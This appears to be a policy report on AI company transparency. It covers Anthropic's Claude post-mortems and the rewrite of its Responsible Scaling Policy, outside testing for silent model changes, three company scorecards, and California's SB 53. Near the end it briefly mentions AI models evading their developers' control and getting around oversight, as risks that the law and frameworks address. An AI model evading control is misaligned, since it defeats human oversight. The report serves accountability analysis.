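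Anthropic was slow to diagnose the problem partly because its tests did not capture what users were reporting and its privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations. When complaints spiked on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. A shared, dated log would have listed both events where Anthropic's engineers and customers could see them. It might also have settled when Anthropic released the code behind the third bug, which the post-mortem dates to both 25 and 26 August.

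In April 2026 Anthropic published another post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays, and explained this to users in the product. A bug introduced on 26 March made Claude lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, and a later test showed that the instruction reduced performance by 3%. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April.

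It then reset usage limits for every subscriber. This was a modest remedy, but most of the commitments considered so far offer no remedy. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

### Detecting unlogged changes from outside

Outsiders can look for unannounced changes by sending a model the same prompts, with the same settings, every day or week. They choose prompts whose answers a program can grade, and record the score each time. If the score moves by more than chance can explain, something has changed.

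Chance can account for much of the difference between two test runs, because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly. Two runs on the same unchanged model will differ by up to about 5 percentage points 95% of the time, so a 3-point fall would be weak evidence that the model had changed. A tester would need around 1,400 questions to narrow that margin to 3 points. Rare faults are even harder to catch. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, it would have affected about four prompts in a run of 500.

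Even a clear fall in test results does not prove that the company changed the model. In August 2025, a tester could have measured a real decline in Claude's answers and concluded that Anthropic had quietly swapped in a cheaper model, although the weights had not changed. In spring 2026, a test run through Claude Code could have shown a decline while the same test through the API showed none. Testers can narrow down the cause by running the test through both, but they can't see which server answered.

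A lower score may not mean a less capable model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version put formatting marks around the code, which stopped it from running as the researchers had extracted it.

A model's behavior can also change while its test scores stay steady. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline in 2025, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Repeated testing is most useful for raising questions, and a change log would let the company answer them quickly.

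### How Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment

Companies should find policy changes easier to log, because the texts are short and revisions are infrequent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, has a public version history going back to September 2023. The most disputed change is in version 3.0, from February 2026.

The original policy required stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the level its models required. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The table compares that text with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

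| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses training if a new model matches one that needs ASL-3 security and that security is not in place | For highly capable models, Anthropic delays if it has a clear lead and lacks a strong safety case, or if its safeguards fall short of those of competitors who all have strong ones |
| Weaker safeguards elsewhere | A footnote allows Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to follow alone |
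| Security against state-level theft of weights | Required if a model could dramatically accelerate AI development | Recommended for the industry |
| Models that can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Anthropic must write a case that it has reduced the risks of misaligned goals to acceptable levels | No separate threshold |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included in the thresholds | Absent from the thresholds |
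| Public reporting | Summaries of capability and safeguards reports when a model is deployed | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

For now, "highly capable" means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

A reader would learn very little of this from the log. The entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, one calling it a "comprehensive rewrite" and the other linking to an announcement. Anthropic (2026) explains its reasoning at length there but does not mention pausing. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in his own post that its biggest change was moving away from implied commitments to pause.

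In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to record "any differences from the prior draft in a change log". Its page of past versions offers redlines (copies with the edits marked) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would have been hard to read, but Anthropic could have listed the commitments it dropped.

Anthropic has logged smaller changes much more carefully. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, and Anthropic explains five separate changes in that version in the log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In one unflattering change, Anthropic went from promising to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who hold regular clearance to promising to share them with at least 200 employees. The entry includes the old rule, the new rule and Anthropic's reason, which is that some material is too sensitive to circulate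 widely in a growing company.

The dates in the version history are also useful. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 that month, so it narrowed the standard just as the standard began to apply. Its stated reason was that the relevant threats mostly do not depend on insiders stealing the model. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. Neither episode proves bad faith, but outsiders can raise the question only because Anthropic published the dates.

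One edit, to the rule on when Anthropic must publish changes, appears in neither the log nor the announcement. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect, while version 3.0 allows it to publish them on the same day, as it did with version 3.0 itself.

### The case for the change and the reply

Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It adds that its thresholds proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic also says that governments have moved slowly and that a company may be unable to build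 the strongest safeguards alone. For example, a RAND report describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

The most careful outside comparison is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, published by the research organisation GovAI. Their view was negative at first but became more positive. They report another argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or even a pause. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and that the new Risk Reports cover some models the public cannot use. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep.

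They also worry that a report calling the risk unacceptable while justifying the release would not send governments as dramatic a signal as a pause would have. They are concerned that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that other companies may cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent.

The critics' reply is mostly about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz welcomes the fact that Anthropic announced the change before it had to act on it, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still answer for having promised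 it. Mowshowitz adds that hardly anyone wants the company to pause merely because it once said it would, so the disagreement is largely about what consequences should follow from breaking a commitment.

The disagreement is also partly about how firm the commitment was. The footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor's conduct posed a serious risk to the world, so defenders can fairly point out that the promise was always conditional. But Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic had presented this as an emergency exception, and that proceeding is now closer to the default. Anthropic itself overlooks the footnote in the introduction to version 3.0, where it says its old commitments applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

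The old pause commitment did well on the first of the four questions because it named an act, a trigger and the officers responsible, but badly on the second because outsiders can't watch a training run. Anthropic announced the rewrite but left readers to find the most important deletion themselves. The only consequence for Anthropic was to its reputation.

### Outside trackers of policy edits

Outsiders can keep a log when a company doesn't. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, tracks changes to their safety policies. Open Terms Archive, which recorded Anthropic's new training default, does similar work for terms of service and privacy policies. The basic method is to save copies of a web page at intervals, compare each copy with the previous one, and have a person explain any important edit. This catches unannounced changes and preserves old wording that the company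 might not want people to see.

Trackers can't show why a company made an edit or whether its conduct also changed. Someone also has to decide which edits matter, though a redline lets readers judge for themselves. Anthropic's two accounts of version 3.1 show how difficult that judgment can be. On its web page, the company says neither of its two main edits significantly changes the policy's substance, but in the policy's own log it lists three edits and concedes that the one to its AI research threshold "involves some substantive changes".

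California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frontier AI frameworks within 30 days. But Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with the law, so readers may still need outside trackers to follow changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

### What logging costs, and whether tiers would help

Companies have reasons not to publish everything in a change log. Anthropic may redact its Risk Reports for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and any of these could apply to a change log too. If an entry disclosed that a filter no longer checks a certain type of request, attackers would know where to try first. A detailed account of a new reward signal could help a competitor.

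The number of small changes also makes logging difficult. OpenAI builds each update from many minor adjustments, and Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware that need different optimisations. Few people would read a log of every server setting. But OpenAI counted only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year, and it could have written a public entry for each without much trouble.

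Under tiered logging, a company would publish a full entry on the day it changes a public model's weights, system prompt or default settings, and summarise routine maintenance monthly. For sensitive changes to safeguards, it would publish only the date and general type, and show the details to an auditor or regulator. Anthropic already does something similar for its Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to disclose, at a high level, when it has redacted the public text.

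Deciding which tier a change belongs to is difficult. The same problem arises under SB 53, which requires a new transparency report only when a developer has "substantially modified" a model. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle, and Anthropic considered its traffic change routine, so a system that sorted changes by their expected effects would have put both in the lowest tier.

A safer rule would sort changes by type and give any change to the weights or system prompt a public entry, however minor it seems. That rule would have covered the GPT-4o update and the instruction that made Claude Code worse, but not the traffic change of 29 August. For changes like that, the company could keep a dated internal record and publish the relevant part when complaints rise. Anthropic had to reconstruct a similar record for its post-mortem anyway.

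## Scoring companies from outside

Change logs help people who follow one company closely, but few customers, journalists or legislators can follow a dozen that closely. Scorecards save them much of the reading. Researchers grade every company on the same fixed list of indicators, which are questions they can answer from evidence, such as whether a company publishes its policy on deleting user data.

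Three large scorecards came out in 2025 and 2026. One counts what companies disclose, one collects experts' grades for how companies manage risk, and one checks companies against their promises to the White House.

### How the Transparency Index counts disclosures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what policies the company applies.

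The researchers wrote the indicators in early 2025, drawing on earlier editions and recent research, and outside reviewers checked them. The researchers then asked 23 companies to report on each indicator for their flagship models. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. For six more, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled the reports themselves from public documents. An AI agent helped them search, and they reviewed everything it found.

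Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond to its draft scores, which often led to further emails and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points.

The scoring can be strict. OpenAI earned the point for its policy on retaining and deleting data, but Anthropic did not, because it left unclear how a user's deletion request would affect the training data for current and future models. (Anthropic's help page now explains this.)

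IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in the project's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The mean was 40.69. One passage gives lower scores for Anthropic and Meta, but the mean matches the scores given here.

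A company can earn the point for having a change log even if the log is incomplete. All 13 companies earned it, including OpenAI, in the same year that OpenAI updated GPT-4o without announcing it. The indicator only covers the log for a company's flagship model, which for OpenAI was o3.

Writer scored 100% on usage data and IBM 80%, although no company gave detailed figures for how much people use its flagship model. Under the 2025 rules, a developer can earn some points by saying that it lacks the information and naming whoever holds it. IBM and Writer both said they lack this data from the businesses that deploy their models, which probably helped their scores. The admission is useful, but it doesn't tell readers how people use the models.

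### Whether companies disclosed less in 2025

The mean score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports a 17-point decrease. But the questions, the companies and the way of gathering evidence all changed between the last two editions, so most of the decrease may not be due to companies becoming more secretive.

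Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and reworded, split or merged old ones to make the other 36. They also made some indicators harder to satisfy. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training.

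The four companies new to the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points, which pulled the mean down. The nine companies in both editions fell by an average of only 5 to 6 points, based on the changes that Wan and colleagues and the website report.

Even that figure mixes two methods. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers compiled the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral. Reports compiled by the researchers score about half as high on average as those written by companies, partly because companies can include previously unpublished information. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fell by less than 2 points, and the 2025 test was harder.

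Some companies' scores changed far more than this small average. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14. The best evidence that some companies actually became less open is how their answers to the same question changed. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it disclosed nothing about its provider. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but gave no figure for its 2025 model.

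Wan and colleagues found a similar retreat on customer policy. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the company detects misuse and when it warns, suspends or bans a user. The o3 card gave much less detail. For example, it said that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may break the rules. OpenAI may have disclosed less without changing how it enforces its policy.

### How the AI Safety Index grades practice

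The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its reviewers judge nine companies on what they do as well as what they publish. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means preparing to keep control of future AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

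The Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on major safety incidents and military use. It chose companies mainly by how capable their models were, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, test results, news reports and other groups' research. Companies could add evidence through a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

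Seven experts in AI and its governance then graded the companies from A+ to F, each covering the domains closest to their expertise. The scale was absolute, so every company could fail, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Reviewers can mark a company down for conduct that contradicts its policies. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but the reviewers faulted Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from criticising the company.

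The report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewers noted that OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its own framework. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

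These four companies nevertheless have the four highest grades for safety frameworks. Anthropic leads with a B-, and its overall grade is C+, as in the previous edition. The reviewers had reason to rank companies with weakened frameworks above DeepSeek and Mistral, which have published none. But the letter grades alone show little penalty for withdrawing a promise.

The new indicator on military use covers decisions about customers that the other two scorecards barely address. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed their bans on military applications. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but maintained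 that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

### From six letters to a score of 2.66

The Institute publishes a numerical score with each overall grade, and Anthropic's is 2.66. But converting Anthropic's six domain letter grades to numbers and averaging them gives a different result.

| Domain | Anthropic's letter | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
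| Current harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |
| Average | | 2.55 |

The difference arises because the Institute averages numbers, not the letters it prints. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Suppose three reviewers gave a company B, B- and C+ in one domain. Their average is 2.67, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. If the Institute rounds down, it prints a C+ but uses 2.67 in the overall score. Anyone calculating the overall score from the printed letters would then use 2.3 for that domain, which is 0.37 too low.

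The Institute calls the letter values "grade boundaries", which suggests that it rounds scores down to a letter. If so, Anthropic's six letters are compatible with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90. The other companies' results support this explanation. All nine overall scores are higher than the average of the letters, and some would probably be lower if the Institute rounded to the nearest letter.

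| Company | Overall grade | Published score | Average of the six letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | 0.12 |

OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the boundary for a C+, and the Institute gives it a C in the table but a C+ in the text. One slightly more generous reviewer could have raised the score to a C+, so a change of one letter between editions is weak evidence that a company has changed.

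### How the White House study scores promises

Wang and colleagues examined whether 16 companies had kept their commitments to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis, so a company could not raise its score with actions it had not disclosed.

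Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, well below the agreement rate for the Transparency Index, and the whole team of authors discussed the rest. The team attributes the disagreements partly to the vague wording of the commitments.

The mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, while Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% in the study's summary but 23% in its table of results. The averages differ because Palantir gets no points for this commitment in the text but full marks in the table. The overall mean of 53% includes Palantir's points, so it comes from a different version of the data than the 17% figure.

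Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. Eight of the 16 got full scores because they made no models that produce audio or images. The other eight averaged 84%.

Wang and colleagues did not accept every claim that companies made. Meta said it had met its commitment to share information because it published material about its models' capabilities and limits. The researchers credited this as public reporting, but counted only non-public exchanges as information sharing. Salesforce cited its program that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but got no point because it did not say that the program covered its AI systems.

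A company could earn a point without keeping its promise in full, because the researchers credited constructive steps even where the company's other conduct worked against the promise. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by partnering with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

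### Where the rankings agree and clash

The table covers the companies that appear in at least two of the scorecards.

| Company | Transparency Index, of 13 | AI Safety Index, of 9 | White House study, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4th (46) | 1st (2.66) | 2nd (80%) |
| OpenAI | 7th (35) | 2nd (2.28) | 1st (83%) |
| Google | 5th (41) | 3rd (2.01) | 3rd (77%) |
| Meta | 9th (31) | 4th (1.32) | Joint 5th (67%) |
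| Amazon | 6th (39) | Not graded | Joint 5th (67%) |
| IBM | 1st (95) | Not graded | 7th (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 8th (32) | 8th (0.47) | Did not sign |
| Alibaba | 10th (26) | 6th (0.87) | Did not sign |
| Mistral | 11th (18) | 9th (0.33) | Did not sign |
| xAI | Joint 12th (14) | 7th (0.65) | Did not sign |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in all three scorecards. Anthropic scores higher than Google in each, and Meta always comes last of the four. OpenAI's rank varies from first in the White House study to third in the Transparency Index, mostly because the indicators cover different things. The Index gives 34 points for disclosing what goes into a company's models, and OpenAI earned at most three of them. The White House commitments don't mention training data or computing power, but they do cover testing for dangerous capabilities and sharing information about risks, where OpenAI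 got full marks.

IBM's results conflict the most. In the White House study, it scored zero for testing its models for dangers, protecting their weights and rewarding people who report flaws. In the Transparency Index, it scored 100% for disclosures about risk. The White House study used evidence up to December 2024, and IBM wrote its own report for the Transparency Index the following spring. The company may have improved its practices in the meantime, or it may have written down for the first time what it was already doing, and the scores don't show which.

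DeepSeek ranks above Alibaba in the Transparency Index but below it in the AI Safety Index because the first measures disclosure and the second measures safety. DeepSeek published more than most companies about the computing power behind its model, which helped its Transparency Index score. The AI Safety Index has no indicator for this disclosure, and its reviewers preferred Alibaba, crediting it with better results on safety tests and a more open account of its model's misaligned behaviour.

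### Which company decisions the scorecards reach

| Company decision | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index | White House study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and access | Permitted users and uses, enforcement figures, largest government contracts | Military use | Published advice on appropriate and inappropriate uses |
| User data | Training on user data, notice to users, retention and deletion | User privacy | Steps to "advance privacy" |
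| Model changes and withdrawals | Change log, protocol for new versions and retirements | Version histories of system prompts only | None |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Stages of release, which may include internal use | Monitoring and control of models during internal use | Protection of the weights from theft, but not how the company uses them |
| Incident disclosure | Protocols for security and misuse incidents | Reports to governments, responses to major incidents | Sharing of information about risks |
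| Pausing | Risk thresholds | Safety frameworks, including promises to pause | None |
| Corporate governance | Oversight body, organisation chart, whistleblower policy | Legal structure, whistleblower policy and track record | Resources and authority of trust and safety teams |

The Transparency Index covers all seven kinds of decision, at least slightly, but gives some of them very little weight. Its indicators on user data and model changes (training on user data, notice of that training, retention and deletion, version protocol, and change log) are worth five points in total. A company could disclose nothing about these matters and still score 95 out of 100. Another five points are available for disclosing energy use, carbon emissions, water use, the computing provider, and the length of the final training run.

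The most useful indicator on withdrawals is whether a company publishes a protocol for new versions and retirements. In its 2024 answers, Amazon said it would tell customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to move from the old ones. In 2025 it said it did not publicly disclose such a protocol for its newer Nova models, although its cloud service does label each model with a stage in its life cycle. Wan and colleagues recorded the change as a step backwards. None of the scorecards grades the length of the notice period.

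The AI Safety Index is the only one of the three with much evidence about how companies use their own models internally. The Future of Life Institute reports that only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing of its models relates to their internal use. OpenAI said that outside testers finished only after employees had been using the model broadly for a period. Answers like this make the survey valuable, even though few companies answer it fully.

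### Objections to the scores

All three scorecards depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves. The Future of Life Institute also uses press reports and independent tests, but it concedes it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are true. It left out some important practices, such as spending on protecting model weights, because companies disclose too little about them. The Transparency Index gave IBM a point for saying its model cost about $10 million to build, and it awards that point whether or not the figure is right.

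Wang and colleagues argue that scoring companies on their own documents is fair because companies control their scores by deciding what to publish. They also argue that companies should expect the public to judge high-profile promises on public evidence. These are good reasons to use a score as a measure of openness, but weaker reasons to use it as a measure of conduct, since a company may score low only because it hasn't published what it does.

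Reliance on judgment is a bigger problem for the AI Safety Index than for the other two. Its reviewers choose their own weights, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects broad agreement or an average of A and F. The Institute acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistent grading. But discretion also lets reviewers consider things a checklist would miss, such as a whistleblower policy that the company undermines in practice.

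The Institute is also an advocate. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and it now grades companies partly on their promises to pause. Other indicators cover whether a company supports AI safety regulation, whether it answered the Institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, also organised by the Institute, against developing superintelligence before scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely.

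The Institute responds that independent reviewers do all the grading, and that it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But some of them have campaigned on AI risk. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which advocates for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They can grade honestly and still share the Institute's view of what a responsible company should do.

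This seems to affect the grades more than the ranking. Existential safety and information sharing are the domains that most reflect the Institute's own campaigns. Removing both and averaging the other four letter grades leaves every company in the same place except Z.ai and Alibaba, whose published scores differ by only 0.01. A reader who thinks the Institute exaggerates the danger may reasonably reject its claim that no company deserves better than a C+, but would find it harder to reject its view that Anthropic does better than xAI.

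Mistral, which came last, made a different complaint, that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, which carries an AFP report. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and change, so it has less control over them than Anthropic has over Claude. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as the one on preventing users from removing safeguards by further training, but it does not explain a failing grade for governance. Mistral's 18 points in the Transparency Index were also for a closed flagship model. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told AFP that his organisation had contacted Mistral many times, but the company did not answer the survey.

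Companies can also tailor what they write to raise their scores. In 2025 the Transparency Index researchers gave companies examples of satisfactory answers, and IBM copied the examples' format in almost every answer. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in. They have tried to prevent empty answers by making the indicators more specific. That may be enough for an index of disclosure, since a useful fact is still useful if a company published it to win a point. It would be more worrying if a company added paragraphs to its safety framework to impress reviewers but did not change its behavior.

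### Other ratings

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks in more depth. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses what the leading companies do to prevent catastrophic risks. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, the same month the Institute published its index. At that point, AI Lab Watch had not changed since September 2025.

These ratings are not fully independent of the larger ones. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied much of the evidence. The institute also drew on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Transparency Index and the White House study, which borrowed its method from the index. When several scorecards agree about a company, part of the reason may be that they share evidence or assumptions about what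 matters.

### Whether scoring changes what companies do

The strongest evidence that scoring leads companies to disclose more comes from the 2024 edition of the Transparency Index, which kept the 100 indicators from 2023 but asked companies to submit their own reports. Fourteen companies did, and they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned about half of their points from these new disclosures. The link between scoring and disclosure is unusually clear here because companies released the information in reports they wrote for the index.

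The new information varied in value. Several companies revealed how much computing power they used to train their flagship models, and several clarified how they enforce their usage policies. Others only confirmed that they had not used human labour to create training data. Wan and colleagues also report that some companies set up internal processes for preparing these disclosures, which is a modest change in how those companies work.

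Disclosing information for one edition does not commit a company to disclosing it for the next, and some of the gains did not last. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its new model and referred instead to its computing providers' sustainability programs.

The evidence on security is promising but less clear. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published no evidence that they protected their model weights. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index described their measures, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to new disclosures prompted by the index. But only six companies appear in both groups, and the two teams used different indicators, so the figures are not a before-and-after comparison.

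The AI Safety Index is harder to credit with particular changes. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, the kind of improvement the Institute had hoped for. But the Institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so Meta might have done the same without the Index.

Scorecards may also work indirectly, by giving other people information they can use. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen (2024) of the Corporate Accountability Index, an older scorecard for technology and telecommunications companies. Kogen examined internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could adapt to their own purposes. A business customer choosing between AI suppliers could use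 a score in a similar way. This may help explain why companies that sell mainly to businesses do best in the Transparency Index, although Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

Almost all of this evidence is about disclosure. If a scorecard leads a company to publish its retention period, users learn how long the company keeps their conversations, but publishing the period does not shorten it. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

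Companies can also stop cooperating. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. xAI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for earlier editions of the AI Safety Index but not for the latest. A company that refuses may lose points, or it may avoid being scored at all. The Transparency Index researchers used public documents to score Anthropic, which did not prepare a report, but gave no score to Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined to take part.

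## What California's SB 53 makes companies publish

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Several companies were doing this voluntarily before Governor Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025. The law covers few kinds of decision, but it prohibits these developers from departing from what they publish, and the state can penalise them if they do.

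### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 29 days to perform that many. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release.

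Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that raised enough money to train a frontier model but has little revenue would have lighter duties.

Computing power is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, though it expected other major companies to cross the threshold soon. DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, even though US government tests found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models. More efficient training could also produce dangerous models with less computing power. From 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the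 law's definitions every year, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion, and it must be one in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
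- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition almost certainly also excludes a chatbot giving bad medical advice to thousands of people in separate conversations, even if more than 50 of them became seriously ill.

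### What a large developer must publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The document has to describe the company's approach to ten matters:

- incorporating national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards based on those assessments;
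- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- securing unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that the company follows these processes;
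- managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

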